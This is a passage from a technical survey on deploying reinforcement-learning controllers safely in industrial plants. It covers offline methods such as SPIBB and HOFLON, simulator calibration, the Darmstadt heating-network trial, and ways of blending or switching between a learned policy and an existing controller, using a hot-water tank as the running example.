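where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return and $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. For the grid, with the team's discount factor of 0.95, a threshold of 20 and 95% confidence, the first term comes to about 128. No policy on the grid can score above 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful there. A follow-up, *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), set the threshold at ten because that worked best in experiments.

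The case for SPIBB therefore depends on its test results, which are good. On the grid with a threshold of 20, it stayed safe even when judged only on the worst 1% of runs. In a simulated helicopter task with 10,000 to 30,000 recorded steps, a standard deep RL algorithm did worse than the existing policy on average. The SPIBB version improved the average, and at thresholds of eight or more it also improved the average of the worst 10% of runs.

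### When the records contain only one action

SPIBB needs an existing controller that sometimes varies its actions given the same inputs, and most plant controllers don't. The tank's on-off rule, for example, always chooses the same action $a_0$ in a given state $s$, so $\pi_b(a_0 \mid s) = 1$ and every other action has probability 0. The other actions never appear in the records, so their counts are zero, which is below any threshold, and SPIBB keeps their probabilities at 0. The probability of $a_0$ therefore stays at 1, whether or not it has enough records. In a state that the plant has never visited, every count is zero and SPIBB copies the existing controller. The method therefore returns the old controller unchanged, however many years of records the owner supplies.

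This is the correct answer to the problem SPIBB addresses. Records from the on-off rule contain no evidence about what happens when someone heats the tank to 80 °C before a price rise, so any prediction based on them would be a guess. Google's engineers had a related problem in the Trane trials, where the predictions of models trained on logs from the old rules did not depend on the actions.

Real records are rarely so uniform, because operators override the controller, engineers retune it, and thresholds change over the years. Plants also measure continuous quantities, so exactly the same state almost never recurs, and a method has to count similar states together. In the helicopter task, Laroche and colleagues gave each recorded step a weight that shrank with its distance from the state in question. On the tank, this method would group records of the burner on at 74.9 °C with records of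 it off at 75.1 °C, so both actions would be represented near the threshold. That could allow small changes there, but the records would still provide no information about 80 °C.

Variety in the records can also mislead. Suppose the tank's owner switches the burner on by hand whenever guests are coming. The records then link manual heating with heavy use of hot water and high bills. If they don't mention the guests, the learned policy may treat early heating as expensive. It is safer to create the variety deliberately. The owner could let a program shift the two thresholds two degrees up or down at random each day, well inside the 85 °C limit, and record every shift. The grid experiments suggest how much such data can help. Plain offline RL became safe with 100 recorded runs when those runs used random moves instead of the existing policy. No plant can accept random moves on that scale, but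 even small planned variations let the learner compare the effects of different settings.

### HOFLON on two simulated processes

Start-ups and product changes suit offline learning because operators often carry them out by hand, each a little differently. Many of those operators are now retiring. Durkin and colleagues, of Imperial College London and Shell, designed HOFLON to learn these procedures from plant logs when no simulator or process model exists.

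HOFLON trains two models on the records and then leaves them fixed. The first is a critic. For each recorded step it learns to predict the discounted reward that the plant actually went on to earn, so it never uses the maximum that causes overestimation during training. The second is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each combination of state and action into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the original. It rebuilds familiar combinations well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the size of its error $\phi(s,a)$ indicates how far an action departs from past experience. At every step the controller searches for the action that maximises

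$$Q(s,a) - \lambda_1 \phi(s,a) - \lambda_2 \lVert a - a_{\text{previous}} \rVert^2$$

The second term discourages unfamiliar actions, and the third discourages sudden moves. The search took about a quarter of a second on a laptop, and the process needs only one decision every half hour.

The first test was the start-up of a simulated polymer reactor, which had to reach a target concentration without overheating. The records covered 20,000 decisions from 100 simulated start-ups of 100 hours each, run by PI controllers (PID controllers without the derivative term) with randomly chosen tuning. The team then ran each new controller 100 times.

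| Controller | Error in polymer concentration | Total reward (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| PI controllers in the records | 0.222 | 10,135 ± 1,561 |
| IQL | 0.242 | 10,583 ± 86 |
| HOFLON | 0.187 | 13,044 ± 139 |

HOFLON earned 23% more reward than IQL and 29% more than the average recorded start-up. IQL earned only slightly more than the recorded controllers but was much more consistent. According to Durkin and colleagues, HOFLON's average start-up earned more reward than the best one in the records.

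In the second test, a simulated paper machine had to switch from paper weighing 64 grams per square metre to paper weighing 102, while the ash content rose from 7% to 17%. HOFLON controlled ash and moisture better than IQL or the recorded controllers, and paper weight slightly worse. Its reported reward was substantially higher, but the size of this gain is uncertain because the results table lists exactly the same rewards for the recorded controllers and IQL as in the reactor test, which is probably a copying error.

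The comparison favours HOFLON in several ways. The team multiplied the PI controllers' tuning constants by random factors between 0.3 and 1, so most of the controllers were weaker than carefully tuned ones. The team's version of IQL also differs from the standard method because it fits the state values to whole-run returns. The team did not compare HOFLON with model predictive control, although the paper cites polyethylene plants where predictive control made product changes 25 to 50% faster. They also tested HOFLON on the same simulator that had produced its records, with the same noise and range of starting conditions, and with no sensor drift or changes in raw material.

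Choosing the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ is also a practical problem. The team used 0.08 and 0.04 for the reactor but 0.45 and 0.0036 for the paper machine, and lists automatic selection as future work. An owner with only records has no simulator for testing different weights. The penalty also discourages unfamiliar actions but doesn't prevent them, so a real plant would still need a separate check that corrects the policy's actions as it runs.

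### Building and calibrating a simulator

A simulator can answer the question that the tank's records can't, namely what happens if someone heats the water to 80 °C. For the tank, one equation is enough:

$$T_{t+1} = T_t + \frac{\Delta t}{mc}\left(P_t - k\,(T_t - T_{\text{room}}) - D_t\right)$$

The new temperature depends on the burner's heat $P_t$, the heat lost through the walls and the heat $D_t$ that the household draws off. The mass $m$ and heat capacity $c$ of the water are known, but the heat-loss constant $k$ is not. Calibration means choosing such constants so that the simulator matches measurements. If the water cools from 72 to 70 °C over five hours on a night when nobody uses it, the tank loses about 465 watts. With the room at 20 °C, $k$ is about 9.1 watts per degree.

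The equation assumes that the whole tank has one temperature. But hot water collects at the top, so a shower may run hot while the thermometer halfway down shows 60 °C. Calibration can't correct this assumption and can only offset the error by making one of the equation's constants inaccurate.

Industrial simulators have the same weakness on a larger scale. The Technical University of Darmstadt built one for the heating network of its ETA Research Factory, using a library of ready-made models for boilers, pumps and storage tanks. The simulator had to reproduce the control software as well as the equipment, since the policy would act through that software. Lademann and colleagues note that manufacturers often don't disclose how their built-in controllers work. Simulators built for the oil companies ENEOS and Aramco also had to take the place of their plants during training.

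In *Framework for the Development and Sim2Real Transfer of Control Strategies*, Lademann, Clement and colleagues compared the Darmstadt simulator with the real network for 24 hours while the old rules still controlled it. The simulator underestimated electricity use by 13.3% and gas use by 11.6%. For the later deployment, they report errors of 6% for electricity and 5% for gas over two days. Some of the calibrated constants were at the limits of their permitted ranges, which suggests that these constants were compensating for a fault in the model or the measurements.

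The errors of 5 or 6% apply to total energy over two days. A simulator can get that total right while predicting gas use two hours too early, and timing is what matters when electricity prices change through the day. The 24-hour comparison also tested the simulator only under conditions that the old rules produce. A learned policy may operate the plant quite differently, and nobody had checked the simulator under those conditions. The records don't cover such conditions either, but a calibrated simulator still makes predictions for them, with no sign that those predictions are untested.

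Training in the simulator ran in seven-day episodes, long enough to include daily price changes and the difference between weekdays and weekends. At one decision every three minutes, each episode contained 3,360 decisions. The program drew the starting conditions at random so that the policy trained on many different situations. The team used proximal policy optimisation, a common RL method that limits how far the policy can change in one update. A mask removed forbidden actions before the policy could choose them, such as shutting down a combined heat and power unit before it had run for three hours. The reward subtracted the costs of electricity, gas and maintenance, along with penalties for cool water and frequent starts. The team set the size of these penalties using the old rules as a reference.

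Detailed simulators also run slowly, because slow heat flows and sudden switching are hard to calculate together. Training has to repeat the simulations many times to find good algorithm settings. The team chose the three-minute interval partly to keep the simulations fast, and did not test whether it was short enough to capture everything that matters.

### The trial on the real heating network

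The Darmstadt network has a gas boiler, two combined heat and power units that burn gas to produce heat and electricity, and a storage tank that can take in heat when it is cheap and release it later. A second tank, which the policy can't control directly, sits between this equipment and the consumers. The water should reach 70 °C when the factory is producing and 55 °C when it only has to heat the building. The policy replaced the supervisory rules, while the lower-level controllers continued to operate the pumps and valves.

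Lademann and colleagues compared the policy with the old rules over 90 simulated days and three days on the real network.

| Measure | Rules, simulated | Policy, simulated | Rules, real | Policy, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (ct/kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall in supply temperature (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Mean running time of heat and power units (h) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
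| CO₂ emissions (g/kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |
| Summed reward | −1,839 | −1,345 | −95 | −297 |

In the simulator, the policy cut operating costs by 18% and did better on every measure except wear, because it ran the heat and power units for much shorter periods. On the real network, it cost 3.6% more than the rules and used energy less efficiently, and only its emissions were still slightly lower. Its water fell short of the target temperature by 3.5 K, more than three times the rules' shortfall, which accounts for most of the difference in reward.

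The rules cost 0.5 cents less per kilowatt-hour on the real network than in the simulator, while the policy cost 1.4 cents more. The simulator therefore overestimated the cost of the rules and underestimated the cost of the policy. Some of this may reflect the difference between 90 days and three. But optimisation also tends to produce this pattern, for the same reason that offline RL overrates actions missing from the data. Training favours whatever scores well in the simulator, including behaviour that exploits its errors, whereas nobody had tuned the old rules to those errors.

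Both in the simulator and on the real network, the policy also kept the controllable storage tank in constant use, switching frequently between charging and discharging, and never turned on the second heat and power unit. This kept temperatures steadier by adding more hot water to the system, but it did not take advantage of changes in electricity prices, which was the tank's purpose. Lademann and colleagues suggest three connected causes: the policy received no forecasts of demand or prices, although the factory could have supplied such signals; the reward may have given too little weight to delayed savings; and the discount factor made future rewards count for too little.

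These causes explain why the policy ignored prices, but not why it did worse on the real network than in the simulator, because it had the same faults in both. The team attributes that gap to the simulator, which did not reproduce the real network closely enough despite its calibration. The storage tank is a plausible source of the mismatch, because the policy used it constantly and the sensors could not show exactly how much heat it held. The experiment did not test this explanation.

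The trial also lasted only three days, which is short for a system that stores heat and follows a weekly pattern. The team controlled the factory's operating mode and its demand for heat and electricity, but not the temperatures at which the two real runs began. A run that starts with a full storage tank needs to generate less heat, which can make a noticeable difference over three days. This especially affects the summed reward. It affects the first five measures less, because the team normalised them for comparison, and four of them still favour the rules. The cost difference of 0.3 cents could easily disappear in a longer trial, but the temperature shortfall is harder to dismiss.

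The results also come from one research site, which, unlike a working factory, can repeat an experiment under controlled conditions. Lademann and colleagues expect further technical, organisational and economic difficulties in productive plants. Lademann, Clement and colleagues (2026) released the data from the experiments in *Supplementary Material*, so other researchers can examine the results. The experiments also included a predictive controller and one in which the machines bid against each other in a small market.

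The team now plans to try offline RL to depend less on the simulator. Records from the old rules alone would show only one action for each situation, but the network has now also run under a learned policy, a predictive controller and a market-based controller, which make different choices in similar situations. These trials may prove more useful as training data than as a comparison of the controllers, though a few days of each would still cover only a small part of what the network can do.

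### What an owner can know before handover

Training before handover is a good way to reject policies. If a policy can't beat the old rules in a simulator after thousands of simulated days of practice, it has little chance on the plant. Engineers can also easily check that the policy obeys its limits, decides in time and does nothing bizarre. In Darmstadt, the simulation already showed the heat and power unit sitting idle, and an engineer who noticed could have asked why before the policy reached the real network.

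Predicting the policy's performance on the plant is much harder. Some methods try to do this from records alone by giving more weight to runs that resemble what the new policy would have done. Laroche and colleagues point out that these methods need exponentially more data as the number of decisions grows. If a controller had picked one of three burner settings at random each time, only one recorded run in 59,049 would match a given sequence of ten decisions. On the tank, ten decisions take less than two hours. If the old controller always responds the same way to the same conditions, no run matches once the new policy departs from it.

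Durkin and colleagues propose a live shadow trial as a further step. The policy receives the plant's real measurements and computes actions, but the existing controller stays in charge, and engineers compare the two. This can reveal a faulty sensor connection or a policy that would fire the burner at 84 °C. They consider it an open research problem to decide how large a disagreement is too large.

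A shadow trial can't measure savings, because the plant never carries out the policy's proposed actions. Suppose the policy proposes heating the tank at four o'clock, but the old rule leaves the burner off. At ten past four, the measured water temperature is 70 °C, although the policy's action would have raised it to 72 °C. The policy bases its next proposal on the 70 °C reading. Because every proposal starts from conditions the old rule produced, the trial can't show how the policy's decisions would work together over an afternoon.

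Only live operation can settle that. The Darmstadt trial is a reasonable model for a first attempt, because it was short, gave the policy a limited set of actions and kept the old rules ready to take over.

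## Adding a learned correction or blending the two controllers

In Darmstadt, either the learned policy or the old rules controlled the heating network at any given moment. The two controllers can also act together, so that every command to the plant combines both outputs. The learned policy then starts with very little influence, and the owner decides how much to increase it.

### A bounded correction

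A residual policy adds a learned correction to the existing controller's action:

$$a = a_{\text{existing}} + a_{\text{learned}}, \qquad |a_{\text{learned}}| \le b$$

Engineers choose the bound $b$. Suppose the hot-water tank has a PID loop with a setpoint of 70 °C, and a learner may move that setpoint by up to $b = 3$ °C. On the first day the learner is untrained, so the setpoint may be anywhere between 67 and 73 °C. If the loop is well tuned, the water stays warm enough for a shower and far below the hard limit of 85 °C.

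The same bound later limits the savings. Heating the tank by 3 degrees takes about 3.5 kWh, and doing so before energy prices rise by 20 cents at 5 p.m. saves about €0.70 a day. Heating the water to 80 °C would save about €2.33, but the bound prevents the learner from choosing that setpoint, however much it has learned. A bound of 10 degrees would allow it, but would also allow a setpoint of 60 °C. An uneven range, from 3 degrees below the old setpoint to 10 degrees above it, would work better because the water can rise further before reaching the hard limit than it can fall before the household becomes uncomfortable.

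It also matters where the correction enters the control system. If the learner adds 1 kW to the burner instead of moving the setpoint, the water rises above the setpoint and the integral term of the PID loop gradually removes the extra 1 kW. Such a correction can speed up the response to a sudden draw of hot water, but the loop counteracts any attempt to store heat before a price rise.

A residual policy needs the existing controller permanently. Without the old setpoint of 70 °C, a correction of +3 °C would set the target water temperature to 3 °C.

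### A residual controller on a simulated chemical plant

Abbas, Chasparis and Kelleher (2023), in *Specialized Deep Residual Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning-Based Controller*, tested a residual policy on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant with 41 measurements and 12 controls. They added the policy's output to that of a PID controller on one feed valve, and the combined controller had to restore the flow after a partial loss of feed. They trained the policy on a 65% disturbance and also tested it at 70%, close to the point where the plant shuts itself down.

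The policy first learned to imitate the PID controller from its records. To stop later training from undoing this, the team used a "cycle of learning", which keeps penalising departures from the PID controller's actions while the policy learns from rewards. A quarter of each training batch also came from these records.

| Controller of the feed valve | Average reward at 65% | Average reward at 70% |
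|---|---|---|
| PID alone | −17.71 | −23.54 |
| Learner alone | −2.58 | −12.25 |
| PID plus learner | −1.85 | −6.25 |

At 65%, the learner took over the whole task and the PID controller's output fell to zero. At 70%, which was not included in training, the learner could not restore the normal flow alone, so the PID controller's output rose again and made up part of the shortfall. An existing controller that reacts to any error is therefore useful even when the learner usually performs better.

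The scores leave out an initial phase in which the two controllers settle down, but a running plant would have to go through it. The training rule pulls the learned part towards the PID controller's action, but the valve receives the sum of the two, so a perfect copy would double the action at first.

In a harder test, the learner received all 41 measurements. After 300 episodes, a plain residual policy scored −21,845, much worse than the PID controller's −14,942. The full method scored −14,274, about 4.5% better than PID. Most of the gain came from a statistical model that activated the learner only when it detected abnormal conditions. With this restriction, the learner scored −14,342 when its action was added to the PID controller's and −14,364 when it acted alone. Scores varied by more than 300 within each method, so this test shows no clear benefit from adding the two actions together.

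### Lowering the existing controller's share

Weighted blending makes it possible to phase the existing controller out:

$$a = k\,a_{\text{existing}} + (1-k)\,a_{\text{learned}}$$

The weight $k$ starts near 1 and falls towards 0. If the old controller's output is 50% burner power and $k$ is 0.9, the learner can move the burner only between 45% and 55%. At $k = 0.5$, the range is 25% to 75%. Blending therefore begins like a tightly bounded correction. As $k$ falls, the plant gradually loses its protection from poor actions by the learner, and the learner gains more room to improve on the old controller.

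In *Reinforcement learning with supervision by a stable controller*, Rosenstein and Barto (2004) similarly ran the existing controller in parallel with the learner, so that it both contributed to the commands and taught the learner. In a talk on the method, *Supervised Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, Rosenstein described the main difficulty as combining two kinds of feedback. The supervisor provides an error, such as "20 points too much burner power", while the reward only scores the result. The two conflict as soon as the learner finds a better action than the supervisor's.

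Lowering $k$ also changes the commands sent to the plant, even when neither controller has changed. Suppose the old controller commands 50% burner power and the learner commands 80%. At $k = 0.5$, the burner runs at 65%. If the owner lowers $k$ to 0.25, it jumps to 72.5%, a setting nobody has tested.

Zhang, Balkcom and Li (2019), in *Towards Physically Safe Reinforcement Learning under Supervision*, dealt with these jumps by training a second network, the pioneer policy, for the next value of $k$. While the current blend runs, the pioneer learns what it would have to output at the lower weight $k'$ to reproduce the blend's successful actions:

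$$a_{\text{pioneer}} = \frac{a_{\text{blend}} - k'\,a_{\text{existing}}}{1-k'}$$

For the burner, this gives (65 − 0.25 × 50) / 0.75 = 70%. When $k$ drops to 0.25, the pioneer replaces the learner and the burner stays at 65%. Ideally, changing the weight does not affect the plant, and any improvement comes from training between changes. As $k$ falls, the training shifts from mostly rewarding agreement with the old controller to mostly rewarding good results.

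The team tested this on a simulated lunar lander, cutting $k$ by 6% every four episodes, which brought it below 0.01 after 300 episodes. Without the pioneer, performance dropped sharply once $k$ fell below 0.47, after roughly 50 episodes. With the pioneer, the average reward stayed above the threshold for a successful landing.

The result depended heavily on the supervisor, which in these tests was also a learned policy. A weak supervisor crashed 54 times in 300 episodes and landed successfully 30 times. The blend crashed 23 times and landed successfully 37 times, which is better but still far too dangerous for a plant. On two other simulated tasks, blending with a weak supervisor led to little or no improvement.

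By the end of the lander experiment, the old controller contributed almost nothing, so this method can remove it from normal operation. But the fixed schedule would have lowered $k$ even if the learner had stopped improving. The published algorithm lowers $k$ only after the blend reaches a target score, which is more sensible for a plant.

### A different weight in each state

A single $k$ gives the learner the same influence under all operating conditions. On the tank, a learner may have thousands of hours of experience at 70 °C and none at 84 °C, so it should have more influence at 70 °C.

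Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Control Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, replaced $k$ with a weight $\beta(s)$ that a neural network computes for each state. The existing controller used MPC with a deliberately inaccurate model. Before training, $\beta$ was close to 1 everywhere. The team then adjusted it towards whatever mixture the critic valued most:

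$$\beta^*(s) = \arg\max_{\beta \in (0,1)} Q\big(s,\; \beta\,a_{\text{MPC}} + (1-\beta)\,a_{\text{learned}}\big)$$

The team tested the method on four simulated tasks, including a chemical reactor that fails if its temperature or concentrations leave a safe range. The blend had no failures in the first 100 training episodes in any of five runs. On the reactor, a standard RL algorithm failed in 99.2 of 100 episodes on average, or 7.4 when it was first trained on the MPC controller's model. An algorithm designed to respect constraints failed in 5.2 after the same initial training. The blend eventually earned more reward than MPC on all four tasks, although it did worse than MPC in some early reactor episodes.

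MPC alone also had no failures, so the blend matched its safety record but did not improve on it. Even if the 500 reactor episodes were independent, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6% per episode, at 95% confidence. In a blood-sugar task, when the team made the simulated patient differ too much from MPC's model, MPC failed, and so did the blend at first. In some of these cases, the learner later adapted well enough to recover.

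In the blood-sugar task, learning was also steadier with a separate weight for each state than with a single weight. Tian and colleagues expect $\beta$ to remain high in states the learner has not visited, but the method doesn't enforce this. The network uses the same parameters for all states, so training at 70 °C can also change the weight at 84 °C, where the critic's estimates are mostly guesses. An engineer could add a rule that fixes $\beta$ at 1 above 80 °C.

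In theory, $\beta$ goes to zero wherever the learner finds the best possible action. In practice, MPC still has to run because $\beta$ never reaches exactly zero and because MPC should take over again in unfamiliar states.

### A weight that depends on disagreement

Lin, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Learning Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control*, worked with a reactor that makes one load of product at a time. The existing controller used iterative learning control (ILC), which corrects the commands for each batch using errors from earlier ones. The learner first copied this controller in simulation. The two then shared control of the cooling water, with the ILC controller receiving the weight

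$$\theta = \left(1 - e^{-1.1\,|a_{\text{learned}} - a_{\text{ILC}}|}\right)\frac{K-n}{K}$$

where $n$ is the number of the current batch and $K$ is 1,000. The first factor gives the ILC controller more weight when the two disagree, and the second reduces its weight over time. The formula determines how far the learner can move the cooling flow away from the ILC controller's command:

| Stage of training | Disagreement of 0.5 L/s | Disagreement of 2 L/s | Disagreement of 5 L/s |
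|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.29 L/s | 0.22 L/s | 0.02 L/s |
| Batch 500 | 0.39 L/s | 1.11 L/s | 2.51 L/s |
| Batch 1,000 | 0.50 L/s | 2.00 L/s | 5.00 L/s |

At the start, the plant is well protected. The learner can shift the flow by at most about 0.33 L/s, so even its most extreme proposals have almost no effect. Halfway through the schedule, half of an extreme proposal reaches the plant, and by batch 1,000 all of it does. The learner's share grows whether or not the learner has become reliable. Since each simulated batch lasts an hour, the protection would run out after about six weeks of continuous production.

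Lin and colleagues report that their method tracked the desired temperature well from the first shared batch, while the same RL algorithm without guidance started badly and never caught up. They show this comparison only in charts. The finished policy is meant to run without the ILC controller, but they do not compare the performance of the two. The reward also continued to penalise disagreement with the ILC controller, which discourages the learner from outperforming it. The experiment therefore supports a smooth handover in simulation, but it gives a plant owner no evidence that replacing the ILC controller is worthwhile.

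In *Synergistic Integration of Reinforcement Learning with Conventional Process Control*, Bhattacharyya (2024) sets the weights by performance instead of by date. The algorithm scores the learner and the existing PID loops on their recent results, with newer results counting for more. If the learner gets worse, the loops regain full control. In a simulated plant that switches between making hydrogen and electricity, the combination reportedly learned a better policy than the loops, but the conference abstract gives no figures. Scoring each controller is also difficult while both are acting, because the plant responds only to their combined output. Bhattacharyya hopes to phase out the PID loops eventually, but they can protect the plant in unfamiliar conditions only if they remain available.

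### When the average of two good actions is bad

All these blends assume that a mixture of two acceptable actions is also acceptable. This is true when the acceptable actions form a simple range. If both controllers choose setpoints between 65 and 80 °C, any weighted average of the two is also within that range. The assumption often fails for equipment that must be either off or running above some minimum.

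Suppose two gas burners heat the tank, each with its own valve, and a flame goes out if its valve is less than 60% open. The existing controller opens valve 1 fully and closes valve 2. The learned controller does the opposite, perhaps because burner 2 is more efficient. Either choice heats the water properly. Averaging the two controllers' commands with equal weights opens both valves to 50%, so neither burner stays lit and gas escapes until a flame detector shuts off the supply.

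A more cautious weight doesn't help. At $k = 0.9$, burner 1 works, but valve 2 is 10% open and releases unburned gas. Every value of $k$ between 0 and 1 leaves at least one valve partly open and below 60%, so blending can't move gradually from one good action to the other without releasing unburned gas. A small residual correction to a closed valve also releases unburned gas, because it opens the valve slightly.

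Training the learner on the results of the blend, as Zhang's and Tian's teams did, only partly solves this. The learner can learn that partly open valves score badly, and therefore to keep valve 2 closed. But as long as the old controller has any weight in the blend, valve 1 stays at least partly open, so the learner cannot test burner 2 alone.

Averaging can also make a plant mathematically unstable, even when every valve position is allowed. For example, suppose two connected reactors each have their own cooling valve. Without control, a temperature error in one reactor causes an error three times as large in the other a minute later. The existing controller uses only valve 2, which cancels the effect of reactor 1 on reactor 2. The learner uses only valve 1, which cancels the effect of reactor 2 on reactor 1. If both reactors start 1 degree too hot, either controller alone removes all the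 error within two minutes, though one reactor is briefly 3 degrees too hot.

With equal weights, each valve cancels only half of the effect. Both errors then grow from 1 degree to 1.5, 2.25 and 3.4. More generally, the errors change by an average factor per minute of

$$3\sqrt{k(1-k)}$$

which is below 1 only if $k$ is above about 0.87 or below about 0.13. An owner who lowered $k$ slowly would see good control at first, then growing temperature swings, although both controllers are stable. Engineers therefore need to test the intermediate blends as well as the two controllers.

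### Multiplying probabilities instead

Policy intersection avoids averages by combining the probabilities of actions:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_{\text{learner}}(a \mid s)\;\pi_{\text{advisor}}(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} \pi_{\text{learner}}(a' \mid s)\;\pi_{\text{advisor}}(a' \mid s)}$$

Suppose an advisor chooses burner 1 with probability 95% and burner 2 with 5%, while the learner chooses them with 10% and 90%. Multiplying the two probabilities for each burner gives 0.095 and 0.045, so after normalization the combined policy picks burner 1 about 68% of the time and burner 2 about 32%. It never opens both valves halfway, because both policies give that action zero probability.

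*Transferring Multiple Policies to Hotstart Reinforcement Learning* (Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2023) adapted this idea to a simulation of three air compressors. The compressors had to keep a tank between 3 and 5 bar while using little energy. Each could be off or run at 400 to 600 revolutions per minute. If one controller ran only compressor 1 at 600 and another ran only compressor 2 at 600, averaging their outputs would set both compressors to 300. The simulator would raise both to the minimum of 400, so two compressors would run instead of one.

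Motor speed is continuous, so the program could not list every action. It drew many candidate actions from the learner, weighted each by how likely the advisor was to choose it, and picked one at random using those weights. The advisors were up to 16 policies that the team had already trained on compressors and tanks of different sizes. When there were several, the program chose one advisor at random at each step.

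This worked better than continuing to train one of the old policies. More advisors helped, although all versions eventually reached the same level. But performance dipped badly a few episodes after the start, which would cost the owner money on a real plant. Plisnier and colleagues explain that the advisors had shown the learner only good actions, so its critic rated every action as good. The learner then settled on an arbitrary action and took time to learn that this was a mistake. In the simulation, a backup controller ran all the compressors at full speed whenever the pressure fell below 3 bar.

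The advisors stayed active during training, and the team did not test removing them. The learner is a complete policy, so it could in principle run without them, though the plant would still need the backup controller.

Most existing plant controllers would make poor advisors because they don't choose at random. If the old rule always picks burner 1, every other action has probability zero, and multiplying by zero leaves the learner no influence. An engineer could assign the other actions a small probability, but would then have to decide which of them are safe enough to allow. The method also makes a new random choice at every step. With a decision every ten minutes, the tank might keep switching between its burners, which would wear them out. Equipment like this needs a method that chooses one controller and keeps using it for a while.

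## Switching control between the old controller and the learner

A switching method takes each command from either the old controller or the learner and never combines the two. With the pair of gas burners, one valve is then always fully open and the other closed, so no unburned gas escapes. The methods differ in who decides which controller acts, what evidence the decision is based on, and whether the old controller can take back control. An owner can give any of them a separate fallback that triggers at a safety limit.

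### Letting the old controller start

In jump-start RL, a schedule decides. Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning*, let the existing controller begin every episode and hand over to the learner after $h$ steps:

$$a_t = \begin{cases} a_{\text{existing}} & t \le h \\ a_{\text{learned}} & t > h \end{cases}$$

Suppose each day on the hot-water tank is an episode of 144 ten-minute decisions. At first, the old rule runs the tank until 10 p.m. and the learner runs it for the last two hours. Once the learner does that well, it takes over at 8 p.m., then at 6 p.m., and eventually runs the whole day. Each new stretch therefore leads into hours the learner has already practised. By the time it takes over at 4 p.m., it has learned what hot water is worth after energy prices rise at 5 p.m., so it can decide whether to heat early.

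The two controllers are tested together at regular intervals, and the handover moves to the next, earlier stage only if the average of the last few tests is within a set percentage of the best earlier average. In one task, in which a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze, a tolerance of 15% led to an average score of about 54, compared with about 70 for tolerances of 0% and 5%. Each figure averages only three runs, but it is plausible that a loose tolerance lets the learner move on before it has mastered the current stage.

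Measured performance is better evidence than a critic's estimate, but it takes time to collect. The maze experiments measured performance every 10,000 steps, an interval that would last 69 days on the tank.

Uchendu and colleagues show why starting the learner as a copy of the old controller, though simpler, often fails when the learner has a critic. The copied policy performs well at first, but the new critic's estimates are random and push the policy away from its good actions. Jump-start RL avoids this because the old controller keeps acting while the critic learns.

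Jump-start RL helped most when demonstrations were scarce. In a simulated task, a robot arm had to pick up any object from a bin after seeing only 20 demonstrations. A policy trained to imitate the demonstrations succeeded 19% of the time, and a standard RL algorithm never succeeded. Jump-start RL, with the imitation policy as its existing controller, reached 91%. With 2,000 demonstrations, the standard algorithm reached 92% and jump-start RL 93%. Most plants have years of records and a controller that already works, so they may gain less learning speed than the robot did, and the gradual handover would be more valuable to them than the faster learning.

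A theorem in the paper shows that the number of samples needed grows far more slowly with task length than under simple random exploration. The theorem assumes that the existing controller regularly visits the states that the best policy would visit. The tank's old rule fails this condition, because the best policy might heat the water to 80 °C before 5 p.m. and the rule never goes above 75 °C. The learner could still discover 80 °C by experimenting, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that this would happen quickly.

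Within an episode, control passes to the learner once and does not return. If the learner lets the tank go cold at 9 p.m., the old rule does not regain control until midnight. The published algorithm also never moves the handover back to a later hour if the learner gets worse. A variant that chose the handover time at random in each episode eventually did about as well on the grasping tasks. On a plant, this variant would put an untrained learner in control for some whole days.

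### Acting only where the learner's proposal looks better

Gassert and Althoff (2024), in *Stepping Out of the Shadows*, let a critic decide at every step. Both controllers propose an action, and the plant receives the learner's only if the critic rates it higher:

$$a = \begin{cases} a_{\text{learned}} & \text{if } Q(s, a_{\text{learned}}) > Q(s, a_{\text{existing}}) \\ a_{\text{existing}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

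Suppose the tank is at 72 °C at four o'clock. The old controller proposes leaving the burner off, with an estimated future cost of €4.00, and the learner proposes switching it on, with an estimated cost of €3.40. The learner takes control because its estimate is lower. Ten minutes later, control can return to the old controller. Both controllers remain in use after training, so the learner doesn't need to learn to handle situations that the old controller already handles well.

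Gassert and Althoff call this "shadow mode", even though the learner acts on the plant. Engineers usually use the term for a trial in which the policy never acts on the plant, like the one the HOFLON team proposed.

In the test, a simulated point had to reach a goal in a square area, usually with a wall somewhere in it. The existing controller always moved the point straight towards the goal, which is the best strategy unless the wall is in the way. In that case, the point gets stuck behind the wall. Reaching the goal earned 500 points and each step cost one. Without help, a standard RL algorithm learned nothing from this reward alone, because it never reached the goal by chance. Extra points for getting closer made it move in the right direction, but it still failed to hit the goal precisely.

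The critic-based combination learned to get around the wall using only a reward for reaching the goal. A map of its decisions shows that the learner took over mainly behind the wall, where the old controller fails. The old controller still chose more than 90% of the actions.

Gassert and Althoff also tried a version in which the learner decided when to take over from the existing controller. It produced a number between 0 and 1 alongside each action, and the action went ahead only if that number exceeded a threshold. With the simple reward, the learner ended up deferring to the existing controller, because this already earned a good score and it stopped searching for anything better. Adding a reward for progress, or a penalty for proposing actions far from the existing controller's, fixed this. With these additions, this version did slightly better than the critic-based one, but someone had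 to choose the size of the penalty.

The experiment suits switching unusually well, because the old controller has one obvious fault in one place. Hitting the wall was also harmless, since the point just stayed where it was. On a plant, the first weeks would be the main concern. A new critic's estimates are random, so comparing them can't show which controller's action is better, and Gassert and Althoff report that the learner acted more often early in training under this rule. The comparison also favours the learner later on, because training moves it towards actions the critic rates highly, including those the critic overrates. An engineer could require the learner's estimated saving to exceed some margin, such as €0.50, before it acts, though this would block only small errors.

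### The agency-transfer method

Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues (2026), in *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique*, combine a critic with a schedule and remove the old controller at the end. At each step, the learner acts if either of two conditions holds:

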